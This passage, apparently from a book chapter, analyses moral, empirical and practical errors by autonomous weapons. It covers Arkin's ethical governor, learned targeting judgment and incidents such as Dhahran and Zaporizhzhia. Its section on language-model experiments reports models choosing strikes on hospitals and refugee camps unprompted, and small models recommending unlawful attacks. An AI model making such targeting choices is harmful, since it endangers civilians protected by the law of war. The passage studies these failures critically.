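The reply is fair, but it concerns how broadly the claims apply, not how likely they are to be true. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it has no exceptions, but nobody has proved it. Danaher finds the anti-codifiability thesis plausible enough but would not bet his life on it, and he doubts that anyone could prove it well enough to persuade people to reject these weapons. This matters to a government deciding whether to ban them, because it cannot be very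 confident that the thesis is true.

Even if the argument is sound and machines cannot exercise moral judgment, we would not know how often they would make moral errors, because a machine without moral judgment can still reach the right verdict. Generalizations that hold "for the most part" may hold in 99 cases out of 100, and in nearly all cases if the weapon's job is narrow enough. A weapon that attacks only warships on the open sea, for example, will meet few of the cases that trouble McDowell. The direction of the errors also matters. A code that forbids too much is incomplete, but when it gets a case wrong, the weapon mostly holds fire.

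### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a weapon that works this way in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He pointed to soldiers' record of violations and argued that a machine need only do better than they do. His design puts an "ethical governor" between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The philosopher Don Howard (2023), in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, describes the checking process, which he calls the "Ethical Adaptor". It works roughly as follows.

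1. Before the mission, people load the relevant parts of the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement, and the coordinates of places where the weapon may not fire, such as hospitals and schools.
2. During the mission, the targeting software proposes an attack.
3. The governor compares the proposal with each constraint. A red cross on the roof or a position inside a no-fire area is enough to block it.
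4. The weapon can fire only if the attack satisfies every constraint. If the system is unsure what the target is or whether a rule applies, it holds fire.
5. A human operator can override the block, and the system warns that the attack may be a war crime.

Holding fire when in doubt is easier for a robot, which risks only itself, than for a soldier. But Howard notes that this default is a design choice, and another army could build the same machine to fire when in doubt.

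In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on it, because the hospital's coordinates would have been in a no-fire area. That is plausible if the coordinates were loaded correctly. But a governor that relied on the outdated target record for the school in Minab would not have blocked an attack on the school. A list of protected places mainly prevents empirical errors, because it supplies a fact that the sensors or the crew missed.

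Proportionality is a harder test of the governor because the constraint contains a judgment. Suppose commanders encode it as a table of the most civilian deaths they will accept for each target: none for a supply lorry, two for a rocket launcher, five for a headquarters. The governor would block the attack on the blankets. But it would allow up to two civilian deaths whether the launcher had no rockets left or was about to fire on a crowded market. The commanders could add a row for empty launchers, then another for launchers whose crews are about to surrender, and would soon face McDowell's problem.

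They could also set every limit to zero. The governor would then block almost all excessive attacks, including many it could not recognise as excessive, but it would also leave the launcher free to fire on the market. This is the best answer Arkin's design offers to the anti-codifiability argument. People make the moral judgments in advance, roughly and cautiously, and the machine only has to apply them. This approach works if armies accept the missed targets, but they may not.

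Someone also has to decide which standard to encode. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) lists several that researchers have proposed, including Kant's absolute prohibitions, a utilitarian weighing of harms and benefits, W. D. Ross's list of duties that can override one another, and Arkin's choice, the laws of war. These standards can lead to different decisions on the same facts. Suppose the lookout on the clinic roof is directing artillery that will kill a hundred people elsewhere. A utilitarian program might permit an attack that kills the forty patients, while an absolute ban on killing innocent people would forbid it.

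Howard replies that for weapons the choice is largely settled, because most states have ratified the main treaties. Bellaby doubts that even this law is detailed enough to program. Both have a point, because states agree on the wording "the harm must not be excessive", but a programmer still needs to know what counts as excessive.

Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* describes the programmer's options as a trilemma. If the programmer gives every moral term a strict, fixed meaning, the machine will apply the rules mechanically in cases where almost everyone would make an exception. If the programmer leaves the terms flexible, the machine may find an interpretation that permits something terrible. If the programmer has the machine learn the meaning of the terms from human behaviour, it may also learn to behave as badly as people do.

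### Judgment learned from examples

A learning system is trained on cases rather than given a table of limits. A developer might start with 50,000 descriptions of possible attacks, each giving the target, the expected civilian harm and the expected military gain. Military lawyers would mark each one permissible or impermissible. Training then works as it does for recognition software, and continues until the system's verdicts match the lawyers' in most cases. The developer keeps a few thousand cases out of training to test whether the verdicts also match on those. In the field, the system receives a new description and produces a verdict, usually with a probability.

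Howard favours this approach and has worked on it with Ioan Muntean. They model it on virtue ethics, which treats good conduct as trained habit, and compare the process to bringing up a child. Howard presents it as an addition to Arkin's rules. A weapon could use learned judgment to assess proportionality, along with fixed prohibitions that this judgment could not override.

Arkin objects that learning makes the machine's competence a black box, so the machine cannot reconstruct a justification for its choice and its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and that when asked to justify a moral choice, they rationalise it after the fact. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and points to research on getting learning systems to explain their outputs.

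The answer is more convincing about justification than about prediction. A wrong verdict kills the same people whether or not the system can explain it, so the missing justification matters little when counting errors. Predictability matters more, because an army that knows where its weapons tend to make moral errors can avoid using them there. As with recognition software, a learned system's failures can depend on accidental features of its training data, which makes them harder to predict than soldiers' revenge after an ambush.

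Schieman gives a reason to expect such accidents. He argues that a system trained on lawful conduct would learn, at best, something close to the rule that intentionally targeting civilians is always illegal, but not the rule itself. Suppose that in all 50,000 cases the impermissible attacks had high expected death tolls and the permissible ones had low tolls. The system could label every case correctly by learning that attacks with low expected tolls are permissible. It would then approve the deliberate killing of one civilian, which the law forbids whatever the toll. The test on held-back cases would not reveal the fault, because those cases follow the same pattern.

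Once developers think of this fault, they can fix it by adding cases of single civilians. Schieman worries more that they can never be sure they have thought of everything, because they cannot inspect the trained system to see which rule it learned. He also argues that learned systems do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. That argument is weaker now than when he published it in early 2024, because language models have since become far better at unfamiliar tasks. His point about not knowing which rule a system has learned still holds.

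Training labels can't be better than the people who supply them, so if the lawyers who mark the cases are too permissive, the system will be too. Arvan fears that more capable machines would magnify human failings. But he also thinks that people settle what moral terms mean by imagining possible pasts and futures and negotiating with each other, and that machines with more processing power might do this more reliably.

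### How language models apply the law of war

Researchers can test the judgments of large language models more easily than those of other learned systems. These models generate text using patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing, including a great deal about law and ethics, though the commercial ones were not trained specifically to judge attacks. Experiments can give them the facts in words, so a model that chooses to strike something labelled "refugee camp" has not mistaken it for a barracks. Such tests therefore isolate moral error better than most incidents in war do.

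In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested whether eight models refuse unlawful requests. They wrote 322 prompts asking for violations of the 161 rules of customary humanitarian law identified by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused over 98%, according to a summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Mavi and colleagues also found that a short standard safety instruction improved the explanations in most models, but prompts that used technical language or asked for computer code still exposed weaknesses.

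These results are good, but the test was easy because every prompt openly asked for a violation. A model that refused everything would have scored 100% without being able to tell a lawful attack from an unlawful one. Targeting requests are also seldom openly unlawful; in the Minab operation, for example, nobody appears to have asked for an attack on a school.

Drinkall's experiment gave models a choice of actions instead. In each simulation, six copies of one model played the governments of six invented countries in a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, every government could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. He ran 30 simulations with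 each of three models.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

GPT-4o refused almost every unlawful request in one experiment but, in the other, chose a civilian target in about a third of simulations without being asked to. Refusing an unlawful order and choosing well unprompted seem to be different abilities. The contrast is smaller when individual choices are counted. Six governments taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so 1.5 civilian strikes are about 0.6% of them. But a human commander who regularly chose to strike a hospital or refugee camp once in every few hundred decisions would soon be removed.

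The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of casualties, based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A system that judges single cases well may therefore do worse over a long campaign, and a test of single questions would not detect this.

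Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are rough, and the simulation left out uncertainty and chance events. The models were also playing governments in a crisis, which is very different from making a drone's targeting decisions. Their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

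Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to tactical decisions. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had experts in military law annotate each one. The legal dilemmas include human shields, cultural sites and military objectives next to protected buildings. Li and colleagues then measured how often nine models recommended a lawful course of action and how often they mentioned the applicable legal constraints. Measuring both is useful because a model can state the rule on proportionality and then break it, or comply without mentioning it.

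The largest commercial models mostly complied with the law, but small models designed to run on limited hardware broke it in up to nearly 70% of cases. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering reduced violations. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to four bits per internal number, and it also fell when they removed information from the scenarios. The drop from missing information mixes empirical errors with moral ones, but the compressed models had the same facts as before, so missing facts don't explain their drop.

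The results for small and compressed models matter most for autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can only use a model that runs on its own computer. The 70% figure doesn't measure how often such a drone would attack unlawfully, because Li and colleagues chose scenarios that contained a legal trap, and a drone searching an empty plain for tanks would meet far fewer of these traps.

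The benchmark *ARMOR 2025* (2026) covers more models with shorter questions. It tests 21 commercial and open-source models on 519 prompts drawn from American military doctrine on the law of war, rules of engagement and official ethics. It scores accuracy as well as refusal, so a model cannot do well just by declining to answer. The results showed wide differences between models and systematic failures to follow doctrine.

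All four experiments used publicly available general-purpose models, but armies may be using versions with further training. Claude already ranks targets inside Maven, where it works from intelligence records and a person approves the strike. None of the experiments reproduced that arrangement. The results apply even less to weapons like the Harpy, which make no judgment about proportionality. Drinkall also had no human baseline. The experiments can rank models against each other, but until someone gives serving officers the same scenarios, they can't show whether a model makes more moral errors than the person it would replace.

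## Practical errors: carrying out a sound decision badly

An attack can go wrong even when the system has the facts right and makes the right decision. Suppose a drone crew decides to destroy a rocket launcher in an empty quarry. The launcher is there, nobody else is near it, and the attack is plainly permissible. But one of the missile's fins jams, and the missile hits a campsite two kilometres away.

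A practical error is a mismatch between a sound decision and what the weapon then does. It need not hurt anyone. A missile that misses a soundly chosen target and lands in an empty field is still a practical error. Carrying out an unsound decision badly is not a practical error. If a bomb aimed at a school falls in a lake instead, the miss is lucky, and counting it as a second error would make the attack look worse because the bomb missed the children.

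A weapon can act at the wrong moment, for example by striking a lorry before it has left a village, or it can hit the wrong place. It can use the wrong amount of force, as when a release mechanism drops two bombs after an order for one. (Choosing too big a bomb is a fault in the decision.) A weapon can also continue an attack after someone has cancelled it. A broken part, a software fault or a person pressing the wrong button can cause any of these failures.

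### Mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration of this kind of mismatch in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his performance, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's judgment, and he should correct his notes.

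An autonomous weapon holds both kinds of information. Its identification of a launcher is like the detective's notes and should match the world, so a false identification is an empirical error. Its attack command is like the shopping list, and the weapon's actions should match it, so a missile that departs from a sound command is a practical error. A moral error resembles a case that Anscombe's story leaves out, in which the man buys what is on his list, but the list should never have included it.

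The psychologist James Reason made a similar distinction in *Human Error* (1990). A slip is an action that does not go as planned, usually because attention fails, such as flipping the switch next to the right one. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to set a fuse. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan was wrong, so Reason's mistakes include both empirical and moral errors. His slips and lapses match practical errors less exactly, because he counts them even when the plan was bad, and because they don't cover mechanical failures such as a broken gear.

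The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 shows how much can depend on these differences. In the Center for Naval Analyses account, the operator approved a recommendation to fire. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives a different account, based partly on correspondence with the psychologist John Hawley. In this version, crews kept their batteries on standby after the first shootdown. The radar then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare to engage it. But the battery was in an automatic mode, so "ready" amounted to an order to fire. The battery fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18 for reasons investigators never established.

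If Scharre is right, the false track was an empirical error, but the launch was a practical one, because the operator had decided only to get ready. Scharre says the operator either did not know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. In Reason's terms, forgetting would be a lapse and not knowing a mistake. Better training might prevent the mistake, but a clearer control panel would help prevent both.

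### Aiming error

Rounds scatter even when nothing malfunctions. Engineers usually express this scatter as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point that contains half the rounds. With a CEP of ten metres, half the rounds land more than ten metres from the aim point.

How much farther depends on the pattern of the misses. If they follow a bell curve centred on the aim point and equally wide in every direction, the share landing within *k* times the CEP is 1 − 2^(−*k*²). That gives 50% within one CEP, about 94% within two and 99.8% within three.

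The JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, can be less accurate when it loses the satellite signal. The US Air Force gives its CEP as five metres or less with the signal and thirty metres or less without it. If a farmhouse stood eighty metres from the target, practically no bomb would land that far out with a CEP of five metres, but with a CEP of thirty, about one in 140 would land at least eighty metres from the aim point, some of them towards the farmhouse. Blast and fragments would also cause damage beyond the point where a bomb lands.

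The formula describes ordinary scatter, but the worst misses usually have other causes. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001) lists several for a satellite-guided bomb. Its fins can jam. In a deep valley, it can lose the satellite signal and stop correcting its course. Someone can also enter the wrong elevation for the target. If the elevation is fifty metres too high, a bomb descending at sixty degrees will land about 29 metres past the target.

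CEP also doesn't measure whether the aim point is correct. If someone enters the wrong address, a bomb with a CEP of one metre will reliably destroy the wrong house.

### Delay and the chance to stop

A lorry travelling at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in twenty seconds, so a missile that takes twenty seconds to arrive will miss badly if it flies to where the lorry was at launch. A remote pilot adds further delay, because the video has to reach the pilot, the pilot has to react, and the command has to travel back.

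A homing missile follows its target as it moves, so it will also follow a lorry into a crowded market. It then has to turn away, which requires either a person with a working radio link or software that can recognise the market. Waiting for a better look before firing can mean missing the chance to hit only the lorry.

The longer a weapon stays in the air, the more likely its operators are to have a reason to call off the attack. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a particular radar that its operator intends to hit. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. If a ceasefire begins an hour after launch, a Harpy may still carry out an attack that its army has called off.

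Designers have to decide whether a weapon aborts or continues when it loses contact, and better steering can't remove the trade-off. Aborting prevents attacks that nobody wants any more, but it also lets an enemy with a jammer stop every attack. If the weapon continues, jamming no longer saves the target, but it also prevents the operator from calling off the attack to spare anyone else.

### The gun at Lohatla

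On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Early coverage, such as Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007), described a malfunctioning robotic cannon.

The official account gives a different impression. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, his statement to parliament as defence minister, Lekota (2007) said that eight twin-barrelled guns stood twenty metres apart, facing the same way, to fire at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which they sight each gun on its target and clamp the barrels. In electric mode, the barrels move within boundaries stored in a computer. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung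 all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds down the line in under a second.

A board of inquiry found in January 2008 that a linkage between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, according to the news report *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

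*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that the crew's gun lacked its end-stops, the parts that keep it from turning outside a set arc. Outsiders had little means of settling the disagreement. Years later, a new defence minister confirmed that the inquiry report was complete, but an opposition politician was still demanding its release, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

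Based on the official findings, this was a simple practical error, because the decision to fire at practice targets was sound but the gun was pointing somewhere else. The gun did not select a target, so this was not a failure of autonomy. The incident still shows how little a human supervisor can do about a fast weapon. Eight crews of four stood along that line, and nobody could have stopped a burst that lasted less than a second.

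### The strike north of Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM on an American command post north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. The bomb killed three American soldiers and five Afghan allies and wounded others, including Hamid Karzai, the country's future president.

*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a Washington Post report, gives the most detailed explanation. An air controller on the ground had used a hand-held GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost for a Navy jet, in degrees, minutes and seconds. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he calculated the position again and recorded it. The battery then died, and he replaced it without realising that the receiver would restart showing its own location. He read those coordinates to the bomber. The change of format would have made it harder to notice that the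 new coordinates were for a different place.

Loeb's account rests on one unnamed defence official, and Central Command had not explained the strike at the time. But Thompson (2025) gives the same cause in *First MI Soldier Killed in War on Terror (5 DEC 2001)*, a history published by the US Army's intelligence centre.

The controller knew where the Taliban were, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the decision to bomb them was wrong. His false belief was about the receiver and had no bearing on whether attacking the outpost was permissible, so the error was practical. Reason might well have called it a mistake, since the controller read out the numbers on the screen, just as he intended. The official blamed training and said soldiers needed to know how their equipment works.

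The bomb worked perfectly, so better guidance would not have prevented the deaths. Very simple software could have. The receiver could have displayed no target when it came back on, or it could have compared the requested target with its own position and displayed no target if the two matched.

### Drone hit rates in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine provide the best recent evidence on machine steering. A pilot watches video from the drone and flies it into the target. The last seconds are the hardest because jamming is often strongest near the target, and the signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings.

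Onboard guidance takes over for those seconds. Typically, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software stores what that patch of the image looks like. In each new frame, many times a second, the software finds the patch that matches best, measures how far it is from the centre of the picture, and steers to reduce the distance. This needs no radio link. If a similar vehicle drives across the view, the software may start following that one instead.

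Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives the most prominent estimate of the benefit. As Breaking Defense (2025) reported it, drones with AI guidance are three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. If a person picks the target in both cases, most of the difference in hit rates should come from execution, which makes the comparison more useful here.

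A fourfold improvement in hit rate is possible only if piloted drones hit no more than 25% of the time. If they hit 20% of the time, the estimate implies that drones with onboard guidance would hit 60% to 80% of the time.

This is an analyst's estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. Drones with AI guidance made up only about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases before the planned expansion in 2025. Units may have saved these scarce drones for their best pilots or most promising targets, which would make the guidance look more beneficial than it is.

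Other reports from the same period were less favourable. National Security Journal describes weak guidance algorithms and mediocre performance at the front. It cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, as finding that both armies struggled with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025. Many units turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The journal also quotes someone who would rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI, because the chips and cameras are expensive. At a 20% hit rate, three standard drones have a 49% chance of hitting at least once, if their failures are independent. A single guided drone would do better than that on Bondar's figures, so the preference makes most sense for someone who doubts those figures or has several targets.

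Moving targets were a particular weakness. According to a headline in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, the drones could not yet hit moving trucks, although TAF Drones advertises a module that can follow a moving target.

The technology has spread since then. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that short-range quadcopters began receiving AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Armies probably wouldn't buy so many of these drones if they were useless, but we can't tell from sales how often they hit their targets.

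Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a much lower figure from a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers. The figure is for long-range drones sent against well-defended sites, where air defences stop many of them on the way. It does not contradict Bondar, because steering in the last seconds can't help a drone that has already been shot down.

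None of these figures covers where the drones that missed came down. Every miss wastes a drone, but one that lands in a street rather than a field may also harm civilians. So a fourfold rise in hits need not reduce civilian deaths by the same factor.

### Where machines do better

There is good reason to expect machines to avoid practical errors better than empirical or moral ones. Steering has a clear goal that a computer can measure, which is to close the distance between where the weapon is heading and where it should go. Engineers can test the same approach a thousand times on a range and count the misses without having to decide what "excessive" means. Computers also correct course faster than people can, and they have no hand tremor. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance (steering in the last seconds) and target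 locking among the specific, predictable tasks for which machine learning is easier to put on a drone, though it adds that some of these tasks may need more advanced methods. The Ukrainian evidence is rough, but it supports this expectation for short attacks on stationary targets under jamming.

But even in flying, the advantage depends on conditions. The July 2026 drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building.

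Software introduces faults of its own. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would never matter, but a group of F-22 fighters once lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, a foreseeable condition that nobody had tested.

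A software fault in carrying out a decision, like one in recognition software, is present in every copy, so it can appear everywhere on the same day. Mechanical defects can also be widespread, as with the sheared pins in ten South African guns, but they tend to develop at times that vary from gun to gun.

The damage also depends on how long a fault lasts before someone can correct it. Scharre points out that a malfunctioning Harpy can attack at most one wrong target, because it destroys itself. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles could keep firing until it ran out. A human pilot whose first missile veers into a village will normally stop and find out why, but a machine will do this only if its designers gave it a way to detect that its shots are going astray.

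Machines are weakest at abandoning an attack. If someone on the ground sees a family step out of a doorway near the target vehicle four seconds before impact, a pilot who gets the warning can steer the drone away as long as the link works. If jamming has cut the link and the drone is steering itself, it cannot receive the warning and may hit the vehicle as ordered, within a metre of its aim point.

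## Cases that fall between the three kinds

When a drone hits its target vehicle within a metre of the aim point, just as a family steps out of a doorway beside it, the error is hard to classify because the same flight fits two explanations. If the decision to attack ended when the drone began its dive, the decision was sound and the drone carried it out at the wrong moment, which is a practical error. If the drone was still deciding during the dive whether to continue, it failed to detect the family, which is an empirical error.

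A fair comparison between machines and soldiers needs kinds of error that cover every failure and do not overlap, since otherwise someone may miss a failure or count it twice. Simple cases, such as a drone mistaking a lorry with a crane for a launcher, are easy to classify.

### Whether "combatant" names a fact

A developer can give recognition software categories called "lorry" and "combatant". A vehicle is a lorry because of how its makers built it, but whether a person is a lawful target depends both on facts and on a rule about which facts count. The rule is easy to overlook when the person is an enemy soldier firing from a trench, but it matters much more for civilians. Under guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if their act is likely to do sufficiently serious harm and is meant to help one side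 against the other. The act must also cause the harm directly, and a camera can't record whether it does.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons would lack the interpretive abilities to recognise people who are surrendering, guerrillas without uniforms, or civilians who have joined the fighting. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that engineers already have partial solutions, such as transponders, software that analyses behaviour, several sensors working together, and limits on where and when the weapon may attack. He doubts that telling a civilian from a uniformed, armed combatant is harder than driving, which requires a driverless car to understand a police officer's hand signals and cope with drivers who break the rules.

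That comparison doesn't address the hardest part of the objection, fighters without uniforms. Unlike a traffic officer, who wants drivers to understand her, a guerrilla may survive by looking like everyone else. Dombrovszki admits that deception is common in war but says everyone has an interest in a clear line between combatants and civilians. Guerrillas, however, often have an interest in blurring it. He also concedes that his expectations are speculative and that only experience can show whether autonomous weapons would reduce harm.

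Sensors can settle more in some cases than in others. A farmer crossing a field with a rifle may be guarding sheep or walking to an ambush, and a week of drone surveillance and intercepted calls might show which. Mistaking a shepherd for a fighter would be an empirical error. But even if it is known that the farmer fired mortars at a base on two nights last month and means to do so again, lawyers can still disagree about whether an army may shoot him today while he hoes beans. Under the Red Cross guidance, he regains protection between attacks unless he has a continuous combat role in an armed group. The US Defense Department's law of war manual makes it harder for people who fight repeatedly to regain protection. More sensors would not resolve that disagreement, because both sides already agree on what he did.

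Suppose a nine-year-old girl on a hill phones fighters to tell them where a patrol is. An intercepted call could establish what she is doing. Passing on information for a particular attack can count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and under the Red Cross guidance even children can lose protection this way. Many soldiers would still refuse to shoot her. If they are right, a drone that fired could make a moral error even if it had the facts and her legal status right, so treating her status as a fact would not settle whether to attack.

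The sensing view is most convincing when a soldier drops his rifle and raises one arm. Treaty law protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and stops fighting, so his protection depends on the signal he gives rather than his private intention. Armies can agree on signals and train software to recognise them. A drone that mistakes the raised arm for the start of a grenade throw makes an empirical error. But two observers could describe the gesture identically and still disagree about whether it was clear enough.

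A workable rule is to treat something as a fact only if observers could agree on it while disagreeing about what the law or morality requires. Under this rule, a mistake about what the farmer did is an empirical error, and misapplying "direct part" to a correct account of what he did is a moral error. Criminal law similarly distinguishes mistakes of fact from mistakes of law. The rule counts some technical misreadings of treaties as moral errors, but it fits the definition.

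Heller (2023) argues that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, because bias, emotion and physical limits distort what people see and decide in combat. He could be right even if judging who is a combatant requires interpretation, since frightened soldiers interpret badly too. But to test his prediction on cases like the farmer's, someone would first have to decide which answers were correct.

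Armies can also avoid such cases by limiting what a weapon can attack. For example, a weapon that attacks only submarines doesn't need to classify a farmer's behavior. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, although he still finds something ethically problematic about such targeting.

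### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone on its way to a filling station hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that people had sent the drone to that particular station, and that its software chose the exact object to attack once it was close.

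Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators inferred much of this. They first suspected autonomy because the drones had no antennas and carried Nvidia minicomputers. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish report on the findings, points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The stronger evidence comes from the unencrypted computer, where the investigators say they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

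Nvidia confirmed that it made the minicomputers in the newspaper's photographs, but this gives no information about the code. The photographs also show two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kramer identifies the target only as "most likely propane tanks". The evidence that Russia was testing drones of this type is fairly strong, but it is much less certain what this drone's software selected in its last seconds.

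People chose the type of target. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at filling stations, and at military recruitment centres. It is not clear why. A filling station can be a military objective if it supplies an army, but software that looks only for propane tanks can't be used to determine whom a station supplies. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The planners made a moral error if they knew that the station served only civilians, and an empirical error if they wrongly believed that it fuelled army lorries. The definition of "error" depends only on whether the verdict was wrong, so it covers deliberate attacks on civilian property, though the word may seem too mild for them.

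The recognition software may have worked as intended. The published evidence does not suggest that it mistook another object for a propane tank, or show that it had selected a tank before the crash. But people were running for shelter nearby, and their presence affected whether an attack was permissible. If the software had no category for people, it could not have detected them. Missing them would still be an empirical error, caused by the designers' choice of what the drone should detect.

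As for the miss, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the building in the drone's way was an apartment building. Moffett writes that the drone miscalculated its flight path, but this is his own reading, and Kramer gives no cause. The drone may have detected the building but been unable to climb in time, which would be a failure of execution. Or it may have got its position wrong, since it navigated by comparing the ground with stored images. That would be a factual error, and arguably one that bore on permissibility, because a crash into an apartment building endangers the people in and around it.

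The miss also shows that the definitions of the three kinds do not cover every failure within an attack. If the decision to attack the station was unsound, flying into the wall was not a practical error, even though it determined who died. A direct hit on the tanks might have killed nobody, or many more people.

The three kinds of error cover nearly every wrongful attack. If the decision to attack was unsound, either the facts were wrong or the verdict was wrong despite correct facts. If the decision was sound but the attack still harmed someone it should not have, either something went wrong in carrying it out or the scene changed in a way the system did not detect. Zaporizhzhia is therefore a wrongful attack if the decision to launch it was unsound. The crash belongs in the record but does not count as a second attack.

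### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, traces the failure to a small loss of precision in the battery's computer.

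Patriot confirms a target by detecting it twice. The radar first detects an object that resembles a Scud. The computer then uses the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it will appear next, and marks out an area there called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and tracks it. It filters out anything outside the gate.

The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Because the computer stored only 24 bits of each number, it lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, in which time a Scud travels several hundred metres.

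| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched in the wrong place.

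The battery made an empirical error, a false negative, because it failed to establish that a missile was coming, a fact that bore on whether to fire. A timing fault may sound like a practical error, since acting too late is a standard example of one, but the battery's failure was not that it fired late.

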